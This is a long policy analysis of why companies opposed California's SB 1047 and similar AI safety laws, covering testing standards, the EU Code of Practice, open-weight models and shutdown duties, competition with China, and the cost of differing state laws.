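Suppose a developer wants to know whether a covered model it has trained would help an amateur plan an attack with a pathogen. (The figures here are invented.) It recruits 40 people with no training in biology. Half use only the internet, and half use the internet and the model. Experts judge that 2 of the 20 people without the model produced a workable plan, compared with 5 of the 20 with it.

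The bill's scope is clear to the developer. The bill listed biological weapons that cause mass casualties and excluded information people could have found elsewhere. The results from the internet-only group show what that information is.

Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap in its favour at least as large as the trial's about one time in five. So the developer repeats the trial with 400 people and gets the same proportions, 20 of 200 and 50 of 200. Chance would now produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 trials. The developer can be confident that the model helps people write plans, but still does not know how many of them could carry one out, or whether an increase from 10% to 25% makes the risk unreasonable.

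A developer also has to consider what other people might do to its model. The Assembly committee noted OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The June version of the bill held the original developer responsible for copies fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee, which otherwise defended the bill, wrote that it was not clear a developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

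Supporters of SB 1047 replied that the law has always required people to take reasonable care without listing every precaution. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, for instance, argues that the bill largely clarified a duty developers already had.

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of reasonable care. He reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the larger trial costs the developer $2 million. If it would lower the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by one in 1,000, the expected saving is $10 million and a careful developer would run it. If it would lower the chance by only one in 10,000, the expected saving is $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip it.

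Hand's test gives a clear answer once someone supplies the probability of harm, but in 2024 nobody could do that for frontier models. When patients sue a surgeon, a court can hear from other surgeons about normal practice, whereas developers had been testing frontier models for catastrophic risks for only a few years. The industry's complaint that tests were missing was therefore much stronger than its complaint about the legal standard.

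### Whether the standards existed

Meta complained most directly about the lack of settled standards. In a June 2024 letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's Rob Sherman criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

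The complaint also came from outside the industry. On August 7 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there were no standardised evaluations that would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She also said the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist. This was out of date because June amendments to the bill had replaced a duty to implement guidance with a duty to consider it.

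Four days later, Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answered that NIST had issued a detailed draft on managing misuse in July and that companies had already promised in Seoul to run such tests. He argued that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law. His reply dealt well with Lofgren's claim about guidance but less well with the one about evaluations, since a developer cannot tell from draft advice on managing risk whether its model has passed an evaluation. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the objection on August 19. They acknowledged that the latest amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still called the standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped".

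The California Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, cited the NIST draft in its floor alert as evidence that the federal government was already acting. But if the draft was substantial enough to make a state law unnecessary, developers could also have consulted it when complying with one.

The companies' own safety frameworks also used imprecise terms. OpenAI's December 2023 framework rated a model partly by whether it meaningfully improved people's ability to create a weapon, but gave no figure for how much improvement counted. The Assembly committee said the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. A company could fairly answer that an imprecise term is riskier once a prosecutor can enforce it, but clearer wording would only partly address that concern.

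### What the EU's Code supplied

The EU offers a test of these complaints because it passed a broad law and then wrote the missing detail. Prović (2025) explains in *From Code to Compliance* that the AI Act deliberately used general terms such as "state-of-the-art" so that it would not go out of date. Europe's standards bodies would normally have turned these terms into technical rules, but that can take years. Instead, 13 experts drafted the Code of Practice in eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. Prović works at the EU AI Office, which organised the drafting, and so has an interest in the Code's success.

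The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies to models with systemic risk. Its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies at any time. A company first writes a safety framework that explains how it will find, measure and reduce risks. It must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests for these risks at set points in a model's development, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model.

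The company then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance, allowing a safety margin, and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. It must also protect unreleased models from theft and, in some cases, bring in outside evaluators. It sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release, and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must also name people responsible for risk and give them enough staff and money to do the work.

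| Problem | SB 1047, spring 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models with "similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model of 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; listed harms and others "of comparable severity" | Models with systemic risk; four named risks |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable margin for safety" | "Reasonable care"; no release at "unreasonable risk" | Thresholds that each company sets in advance |
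| Tests | Must incorporate all applicable guidance | Must consider guidance | Methods, timing and documents, but no common pass mark |

Under the Code, the developer in the example would know that it had to test for biological weapons, when to test and what to record. It would also have to choose a threshold before seeing the results, so it could not decide afterwards that 25% was acceptable. But the Code does not specify the threshold. Prović notes that it also requires state-of-the-art safeguards without specifying which ones. The drafters could settle the scope and much of the procedure, but they could not supply measurements that researchers had not yet worked out.

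Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. On July 18, 2025, eight days after the Code came out, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta still had to comply with the AI Act after refusing to sign. Companies that do not sign must show their compliance in some other way, and Prović expected them to face closer scrutiny. Meta had told California that it could not meet standards that did not exist, but when Europe offered it detailed standards, it chose to follow the Act's broad wording instead. This is fairly good evidence that missing detail was not Meta's main objection, at least by 2025.

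Kaplan's complaint could still have been sincere. If a voluntary code goes beyond the law, a company may not know whether regulators will treat the extra promises as binding. Following the copyright chapter also does not guarantee that a company complies with EU copyright law. But companies could sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so doubts about copyright do not explain why Meta signed nothing. In his short post, Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind.

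CCIA, the trade association that had joined the coalition against SB 1047 in May 2024, said the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025). It found this worrying because the Code was supposed to clarify a law "badly in need of clear guidance". A reader's comment beneath the article quotes another line of the statement, which singles out the copyright section as having become worse, so the safety chapter may not have been CCIA's main concern.

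### Too vague and too prescriptive

Several opponents complained that a bill was both too vague and too detailed. In one paragraph of the May 2024 letter, the coalition objected to state rules that "go into as much detail as SB 1047" and to the bill's "lack of clarity and specificity in key definitions". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic likewise found the proposed Frontier Model Division's guidance too inflexible for such an early stage of AI, and part of the amended bill too ambiguous. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. But Wiener had told Lofgren that he was deliberately avoiding rigid requirements, and the section-by-section summary stresses that developers could choose their own methods.

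The two complaints are consistent if they concern different parts of a law. SB 1047 set exact procedures. It required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, give anonymous whistleblowers monthly updates, and keep safety records for five years after withdrawing a model. But it left unclear what result those procedures had to achieve, so a developer could meet every deadline and still not know whether it was allowed to release its model.

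The objections are also consistent if vague wording lets an agency write strict rules later. Anthropic had this worry about the Government Operations Agency, and its shift towards the bill in August suggests that its complaints were more than a bargaining position.

Vagueness and burden are harder to argue together when both complaints concern the same duty. A company that rejects a testing requirement because it lacks detail, and then rejects the detail as a burden, should be able to describe a version it would accept. The May coalition partly did so by proposing to wait for NIST and then consider safety frameworks tied to its standards. By late August, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were saying in their floor alert that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, though they still listed vagueness among its faults. If they meant that, vagueness did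 not drive their opposition.

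## The effect on open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models would have found some of SB 1047's duties hard to meet, however clearly legislators had written them and however many compliance staff the developers hired. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the weights) of these models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a fault or switch the model off, but Meta could do neither to the copies of Llama that people had downloaded. By August 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

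Developers of open-weight models also cannot stop people from removing the safeguards through further training, which may be very cheap. By the Assembly committee's figures, training on one 65-millionth as much text as the original training used is enough to start changing a model's behaviour. If fine-tuning cost as much per word as the original training, altering a model that cost $100 million would cost about $1.50 in computing. Fine-tuning usually takes several passes and some skill, but even a thousand times as much computing would cost only $1,500.

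### The shutdown duty

California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In May 2024, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of an open model as soon as others download it, and that the bill did not explain how a shutdown could then work. Startups called the "killswitch" a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" in a letter quoted in ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz said hackers could exploit a switch built into a model.

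By early June the bill already gave open releases some protection. It limited the shutdown requirement to computers held by the developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a standard licence, without negotiation, which is how most open models reach their users. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was too hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced it with a simpler definition and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", since downloaded models would contain no kill switch.

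The new definition covered "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the requirement of developer control applied only to the derivatives. When Wiener wrote in July that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control, Andreessen Horowitz replied that this was not in the text. The firm was right about the wording, but the drafting flaw may not have mattered much, because the bill counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A copy on a stranger's computer therefore probably fell outside the duty anyway.

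By the end of August, legislators had amended the bill, and the final text limits a full shutdown to training, covered models and derivatives that the developer controls. Wiener's reply was therefore correct about the bill that reached Newsom. The bill still required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement could have stopped a very large user from running somebody else's open model, but it placed no obligation on the model's developer.

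### Altered copies and the $10 million threshold

Other duties in the final text were not limited to copies under the developer's control.

| Duty | Which copies and altered versions it covered |
|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Those the developer controls |
| Protection against theft and unsafe changes | Those the developer controls |
| Incident reports on derivatives | Those the developer controls |
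| Testing whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk | All derivatives |
| Reasonable care to install safeguards | All derivatives |
| Reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | All derivatives |
| No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All derivatives |

The last row mattered most for open models. Suppose two developers train identical models that could materially help someone build a biological weapon, and both train their models to refuse to do so. The closed developer can add filters and ban suspicious users, and might reasonably conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The open developer has to assume that someone will remove the refusals. Unless its safeguards can survive fine-tuning, it may have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model or withhold the weights.

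Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. Its author, a journalist with a degree in computer science, thought Meta's lawyers might advise against releasing any model above the threshold. He also doubted that a court would let Meta weigh a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, against the harm from one large cyberattack. The bill's later change to a reasonable care standard made that defence more plausible under a test like Learned Hand's. But a company would still have had to decide whether to publish weights without knowing how a court would rule, and it could not have withdrawn them afterwards.

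Some supporters of the bill saw no problem in this. Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that any release SB 1047 stopped should have been stopped. That answer is hard to dispute for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but it is less convincing for one whose dangers are uncertain or modest, because the developer might withhold it out of legal caution alone.

In August, legislators tried to reassure the open-source community with a new threshold for fine-tuning. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, nobody who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would count as a developer, and no agency could change that. The amendments also made clear that only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. Otherwise, someone who downloaded a model might have crossed it by accident, because they could not know how much fine-tuning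 others had already done.

The new $10 million threshold would have made little difference at 2024 prices. Under the bill, a fine-tuner already had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to count as a developer. Understanding AI put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million, three times the dollar threshold. The dollar threshold would have started to matter once computing cost a third as much, or if the state had lowered the compute threshold after 2027.

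The bill's fine-tuning thresholds protected people who altered models much more than the companies that published them. Meta was concerned about someone spending $1,500 to remove a model's safeguards, and that person would not have counted as a developer under the bill. In September, Wiener said that developers would not be responsible if someone turned their open model into what was effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). This was true only if the fine-tuning passed both thresholds, because otherwise the original developer kept its duties.

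Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative left out cheaply fine-tuned copies, which might have helped Meta. A cautious lawyer would not have relied on this gap, because the bill also banned releasing a covered model if the model itself might "materially enable" a critical harm. A court could easily decide that publishing the weights had enabled whatever an attacker did with an altered copy. The developer's safety framework also had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

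### What the open-source groups asked for

In June 2024 Meta's Rob Sherman told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases. Meta's complaint could still hold, because a law can make releasing a model unattractive without banning it or regulating the startups that would have used it.

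The AI Alliance asked for the spring version to include an achievable exemption for low-risk models, limits on developers' duties over copies they did not control, and specific exceptions for open-source releases. The existing exemption would have been almost useless to developers of open-weight models, because they would have had to claim it before training began and could not have claimed it if outside experts could bring out a dangerous capability by fine-tuning the model.

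Legislators removed the exemption instead of fixing it. They granted part of the second request by limiting the shutdown, security and reporting duties, but added no general exception for open models. When the bill reached Newsom, the AI Alliance said its concerns from May remained. That was true of the release ban, but legislators had by then corrected the shutdown clause, the Alliance's most concrete complaint.

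Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote a more conciliatory letter on August 8. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster. They objected that a developer would have to identify tests sufficient to show that altered copies of its model were safe. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak for the harms the bill listed, because a word processor does not supply the expertise for a mass-casualty attack, but it is stronger on control, since neither company can see what its users do.

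Legislators granted several of the three groups' requests within weeks. They replaced "reasonable assurance", dropped the demand for tests that "would be sufficient" and removed the Frontier Model Division, whose power over the thresholds had worried the groups. The groups had also complained that the bill's definition of open-source AI left out models released with some restrictions on use. The final text no longer defines the term. The amendments did not address the groups' larger request to divide responsibility between the developer and the people who later use the model.

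The *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto argued that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and so hurt small businesses. Three professors from the University of California, Berkeley, head its list of 228 signatures, at least four of which are duplicates. The first, Ion Stoica, cofounded Databricks, which helps businesses adapt open models such as Llama. Most of the people below the professors are founders, executives, engineers and investors, and three signatories work for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. The letter is good evidence that people who depended on open models were worried, but it is not an independent academic assessment.

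CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber's news service, reported that faculty and graduate students from several University of California campuses had signed a separate statement against the bill. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* addressed the objection about open weights. Its signatories said that many of them worked with both open and closed models, and they compared the bill's liability rules with those already covering food, medicines and buildings.

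### Developers and users of open models

Most of the people who raised this objection would have had no duties under SB 1047. They used open models and feared how Meta would react to the bill. Cole Roberts, a founder of Tulip Trials who signed the veto letter, wrote that his healthcare company could not do its work without open-source AI. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community relied on models trained by big organisations, which would now find it too risky to publish them.

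Wiener's supporters replied, correctly, that the bill exempted existing models. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold of 10^26. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, that computing would have cost about $38 million, so the bill's $100 million cost threshold would have kept the model exempt even if the state later lowered the compute threshold. People who fine-tuned it would also have been exempt, because the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models. The AI Alliance conceded that no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations.

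The reply did not address the users' fear, which was about the next generation of models. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. On that trend, an open model would have passed the threshold about eight months after Llama 3.1. It seems to have taken much longer. None of the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 came from Meta, although developers seldom publish these figures. The users' fear was plausible, but they probably overestimated how soon it would come true.

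The size of the loss would also have depended on how good smaller models became. Understanding AI noted that developers were learning to build mid-sized models that beat the largest models of the previous generation. If that continued, companies might never need to spend $100 million on a model, and open releases would carry on as before. But if the best models kept getting more expensive, SB 1047 could have split the market into strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

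### The exemption in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives open models the kind of exception that the AI Alliance wanted from California. A developer qualifies if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

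The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The heavier duties then apply whether or not the weights are public. The same exemption would not have helped Meta in California, because SB 1047 covered only models trained with at least ten times that much computing power. The largest Llama 3.1 model used enough computing power to fall under the EU's heavier rules but not enough to be covered by SB 1047.

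In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. Andreessen Horowitz blamed European regulation and cited the decision as a warning, but the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply for another year. Meta's willingness to withhold an open model for legal reasons supports the users' fear, but the decision does not show that a frontier safety law was the reason.

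### Which companies the objection fits

Meta had the most to lose. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them, and he expected similar benefits from open models. SB 1047 threatened that strategy as soon as Llama crossed the threshold. A week before the August amendments, Meta's Kevin McKinley called the bill "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Meta declined to discuss the changes afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The amendments left the release ban in place, so Meta's continued opposition is consistent with a sincere concern about open weights, but also with opposition for other reasons.

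Hugging Face hosts open models, and Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it invests in open-source developers. Both stood to lose if others stopped publishing models, so the effect on open-weight models was probably one reason they and many similar organisations opposed the bills.

SB 1047's effect on open-weight models explains almost nothing about why OpenAI and Google opposed it, since their leading models were closed. If anything, the bill might have helped them by discouraging Meta from giving away an alternative. Shivani Mitra, the chief executive of the open-model developer Nous Research, wrote beneath the veto letter that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by "powerful monopolies". But OpenAI and Google were two of the companies best placed to gain from weaker open competition, and they opposed it. They must have thought this advantage was small or expected the bill to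 hurt them more in other ways.

Concern for open weights can account for less of Meta's opposition to new bills since 2026, when it released closed models that it can monitor and switch off. The later state laws had already dropped the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk, and an open developer can publish a safety framework as easily as a closed one. Concern for open weights would therefore be a poor explanation if Meta kept fighting such laws, but any softening could be due to the milder rules as much as to its new models.

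## Competition with China and the call for federal rules

In its letter to Wiener of August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 mainly because it thought California was the wrong government to pass such a law. Its objections had little to do with open weights. OpenAI wrote that national security was a federal matter and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It added that a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China, and that SB 1047 would drive engineers and founders out of the state.

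### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI did not estimate what the bill would cost it and criticised few of the bill's requirements. Its only complaint about the safety frameworks was that state bodies such as the attorney general's office would oversee them. It did not mention the shutdown requirement, the audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports or the penalties, and it praised the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely. OpenAI's reaction to amendments is no test of its objection to state regulation, because no amendment could have made the bill federal.

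OpenAI's strongest argument was that federal bodies such as NIST, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies were best placed to manage risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would spread a small pool of experts thinner by competing for them. Judging whether a model helps with a nuclear weapon may well take classified knowledge that a state attorney general lacks. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and did not stop federal agencies from testing the same models. OpenAI has since endorsed laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with similar catastrophes, so it no longer treats national security as a reason to keep states from regulating at all.

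OpenAI also told Wiener that the federal government was already acting, citing Biden's executive order and "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models" presented by members of Congress. As OpenAI described them, the three bills it had endorsed would support the new federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and train workers, but none of these measures would require a developer to test anything. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, five months after the letter.

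Wiener had expected little from Congress. Ten days before OpenAI wrote to him, he told Zoe Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks".

OpenAI had asked for federal rules before Wiener introduced his bill. Wiener reminded Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended government licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023, and that licensing would have been more intrusive than SB 1047. Axios (2025), reporting an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that by March 2025 the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. The new administration in Washington had the same priorities.

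OpenAI's proposal to that administration the same month asked for relief from state AI laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government, and warned that burdensome state laws would benefit China. So the federal approach the company proposed in 2025 did not include binding safety duties.

### Threats to leave California

OpenAI took part of its warning about relocation from Lofgren, who had written that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. As Wiener explained to Lofgren, SB 1047's duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models. A company that moved its head office or training runs would therefore still have had to comply unless it stopped doing business in the state.

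Leaving the California market would have been expensive. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic's reported rate in July 2026, and earns a hypothetical 5% of it in California. By leaving, it would give up $3.25 billion a year to avoid compliance work that The Future Society estimates at about $1.5 million per model. A company would do this only if it expected the bill's other effects, such as liability and delay, to cost it billions.

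Wiener wrote that companies had made similar threats whenever California passed laws to protect the public, including its data privacy law, and that the predictions had "consistently proven false". He gave no figures, and nobody can know how much investment the state would have attracted without the privacy law. But California remained the centre of the industry, so at least the more dramatic predictions were wrong.

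The threat to withhold products is more believable, since Meta had just kept a Llama model out of the EU. A law can also discourage investment without giving anyone a legal reason to move. A founder choosing between San Francisco and Austin might read SB 1047 as a sign of what California would do next, even though the bill would have applied to her equally in both cities. But OpenAI offered no evidence that anyone was planning to leave. It stayed in San Francisco after Newsom signed SB 53, but that law is much milder, so this is only weak evidence that it would have stayed under SB 1047.

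### How much of a lead there is to lose

SB 1047 could have damaged the American lead over China only if it had delayed American developers by a noticeable fraction of that lead. The size of the lead is disputed, but researchers have measured it.

In April 2026 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) used nine sets of problems in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes its figure more credible, although CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments. Epoch AI found a similar gap using its own index, with Chinese models trailing American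 ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and a range of four to 14 months.

The lead looks small by other measurements. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence based its estimate on LiveBench, a public set of test questions on which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

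Two models can get similar scores on a test that has become too easy for both, even if one is much more capable. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

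The gap also changes quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that China's lag could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had made it harder to copy their models' abilities.

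### What a delay would do to the lead

A seven-month lead is about 30 weeks. A law that delayed every American release by one week would shorten it by about 3%, and a three-week delay would shorten it by 10%. With the three-week delay, the lead would fall to 27 weeks and stay there, unless the delays also held up work on the next generation of models.

SB 1047 required no permit before release, and OpenAI did not say how long a delay it expected. The argument about competition with China is stronger against a law that makes developers finish long evaluations before release. The Future Society assumed nearly six months of outside evaluation for the largest models under Europe's draft rules. If none of that work could start until training ended, the delay would use up most of the American lead.

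Opponents could also have pointed out that SB 1047's threshold would probably not have covered the Chinese companies. Epoch's estimates for three leading Chinese models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Max, range from about 4 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The highest, which Epoch marks as speculative, is less than a sixth of the bill's 10^26. Several American models of 2025 also fell below the threshold, but xAI's largest did not. A compute threshold favours developers who get good results with less compute, and American chip controls have pushed Chinese companies to do that.

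On the other hand, the bill would have protected the lead by requiring developers to guard their models against theft. A rival that stole a frontier model's weights would catch up with that model at once. The requirement would have done little to stop distillation, which needs only access to a model's answers. On September 8, 2026, the FBI and two other federal agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

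Chip exports probably affect the gap with China more than any safety bill. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped.

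Competition with China remains a common argument against safety rules in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that this is the argument he hears. He draws the opposite conclusion from it and plans a bill that would let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared safety tests.

OpenAI has moved some way towards his view. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised in September to advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Such standards might slow Chinese developers too, so he did not contradict Kwon's 2024 letter outright. But he also wrote that strong safeguards were "not a concession against innovation", while Kwon had treated California's safeguards as such a concession.

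### The European version

In Europe, governments cited competition to argue on behalf of companies that were behind. By the autumn of 2023, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to place binding duties on foundation models, later called general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have published model cards describing their systems and faced no sanctions at first. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, a position the trade coalitions later took in California.

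France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, were Europe's best-known hopes of competing with OpenAI and Google, and both argued for lighter rules. Mistral had help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it.

Small companies can object to compliance costs more convincingly than OpenAI can. The Future Society estimated that complying with the Parliament's draft would have taken a share of investment about 19 times as large for a model trained with 10^24 operations as for one trained with 10^26. But legislators can deal with this by sparing smaller models, and the negotiators were already discussing a tiered law. The top tier would at first have covered mainly American companies. The three governments resisted it anyway, perhaps because they expected their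 own companies to grow into it or feared that it would deter investors.

Negotiators reached a deal in December that kept the two tiers and gave open models a partial exemption. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for European independence had ended up helping a large American company. Mistral signed the Code of Practice in 2025, so it evidently found the final rules tolerable.

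American opponents of regulation argue that the country could lose its lead in AI, while European opponents argue that Europe might never catch up. If every government accepted this reasoning, none would regulate first. That is a reason to seek common rules, but both sides have used it to argue for fewer rules at home.

### What a patchwork of state laws costs

The complaint about 50 different sets of rules does not depend on predictions about China, and trade groups have cited figures to support it. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. The great majority concerned matters other than frontier safety, such as deepfakes, hiring and privacy.

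Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, estimated losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. They started with a study predicting that a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination would lower the state's productivity by 1%, then used an economic model to apply a similar loss to the whole country. A second calculation, based on slower investment in AI by small businesses, gave a loss of 92,000 jobs.

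These figures have weaknesses as evidence about frontier safety bills. The Colorado law covered businesses that use AI for decisions about things like jobs and loans. The Chamber's example of a business harmed by the law is a coffee shop, which has no duties under SB 53 or RAISE. Colorado also replaced the law in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to start, so the Chamber's forecast is about rules that never took effect.

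The most serious weakness is that the Chamber applied one state's rules to the entire country, as a uniform federal law would, instead of modeling a patchwork. Its figures are an estimate of the cost of strict rules, and a federal law with the same duties would cost the same. To measure the cost of a patchwork, the Chamber would have had to compare 50 different laws with a single law of equal strictness.

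CCIA's headline figure has similar problems. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The highest estimate of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act, which priced labor at a contract engineer's wage, was $1.11 million in the first year. If all 50 states passed laws that expensive and no work carried over between states, a frontier developer would pay about $56 million, less than a tenth of one percent of $65 billion in revenue. That is a rough upper limit, since in practice most of the work would carry over. For example, a developer could also submit its California safety framework in New York.

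Some state laws do conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 2026 panel where Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He also said that smaller services might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. His example comes from online safety, however, and most differences between the frontier laws are easier to handle. If one state requires incident reports within 72 hours and another allows longer, a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

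A national company therefore tends to follow the strictest state, as the Chamber argues. This raises a fair question about democracy, because Massachusetts legislators could end up setting policy for Texans who never voted for them. The strictest state's influence also gives developers a strong financial reason to want one federal law. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 50 states had an independent 2% chance per year of passing a very burdensome law. The chance of at least one such law in a given year would be 64%. In the burden formula, this risk is part of the cost of possible future rules (U), not the cost of compliance (C). A federal law that overrode the states would cut U sharply, even if it required just as much paperwork.

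### What companies did as federal action came closer

A company that calls for federal rules may want them, or may simply want to be free of state rules. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have offered companies different combinations of federal rules and preemption (the overriding of state laws), as the table shows.

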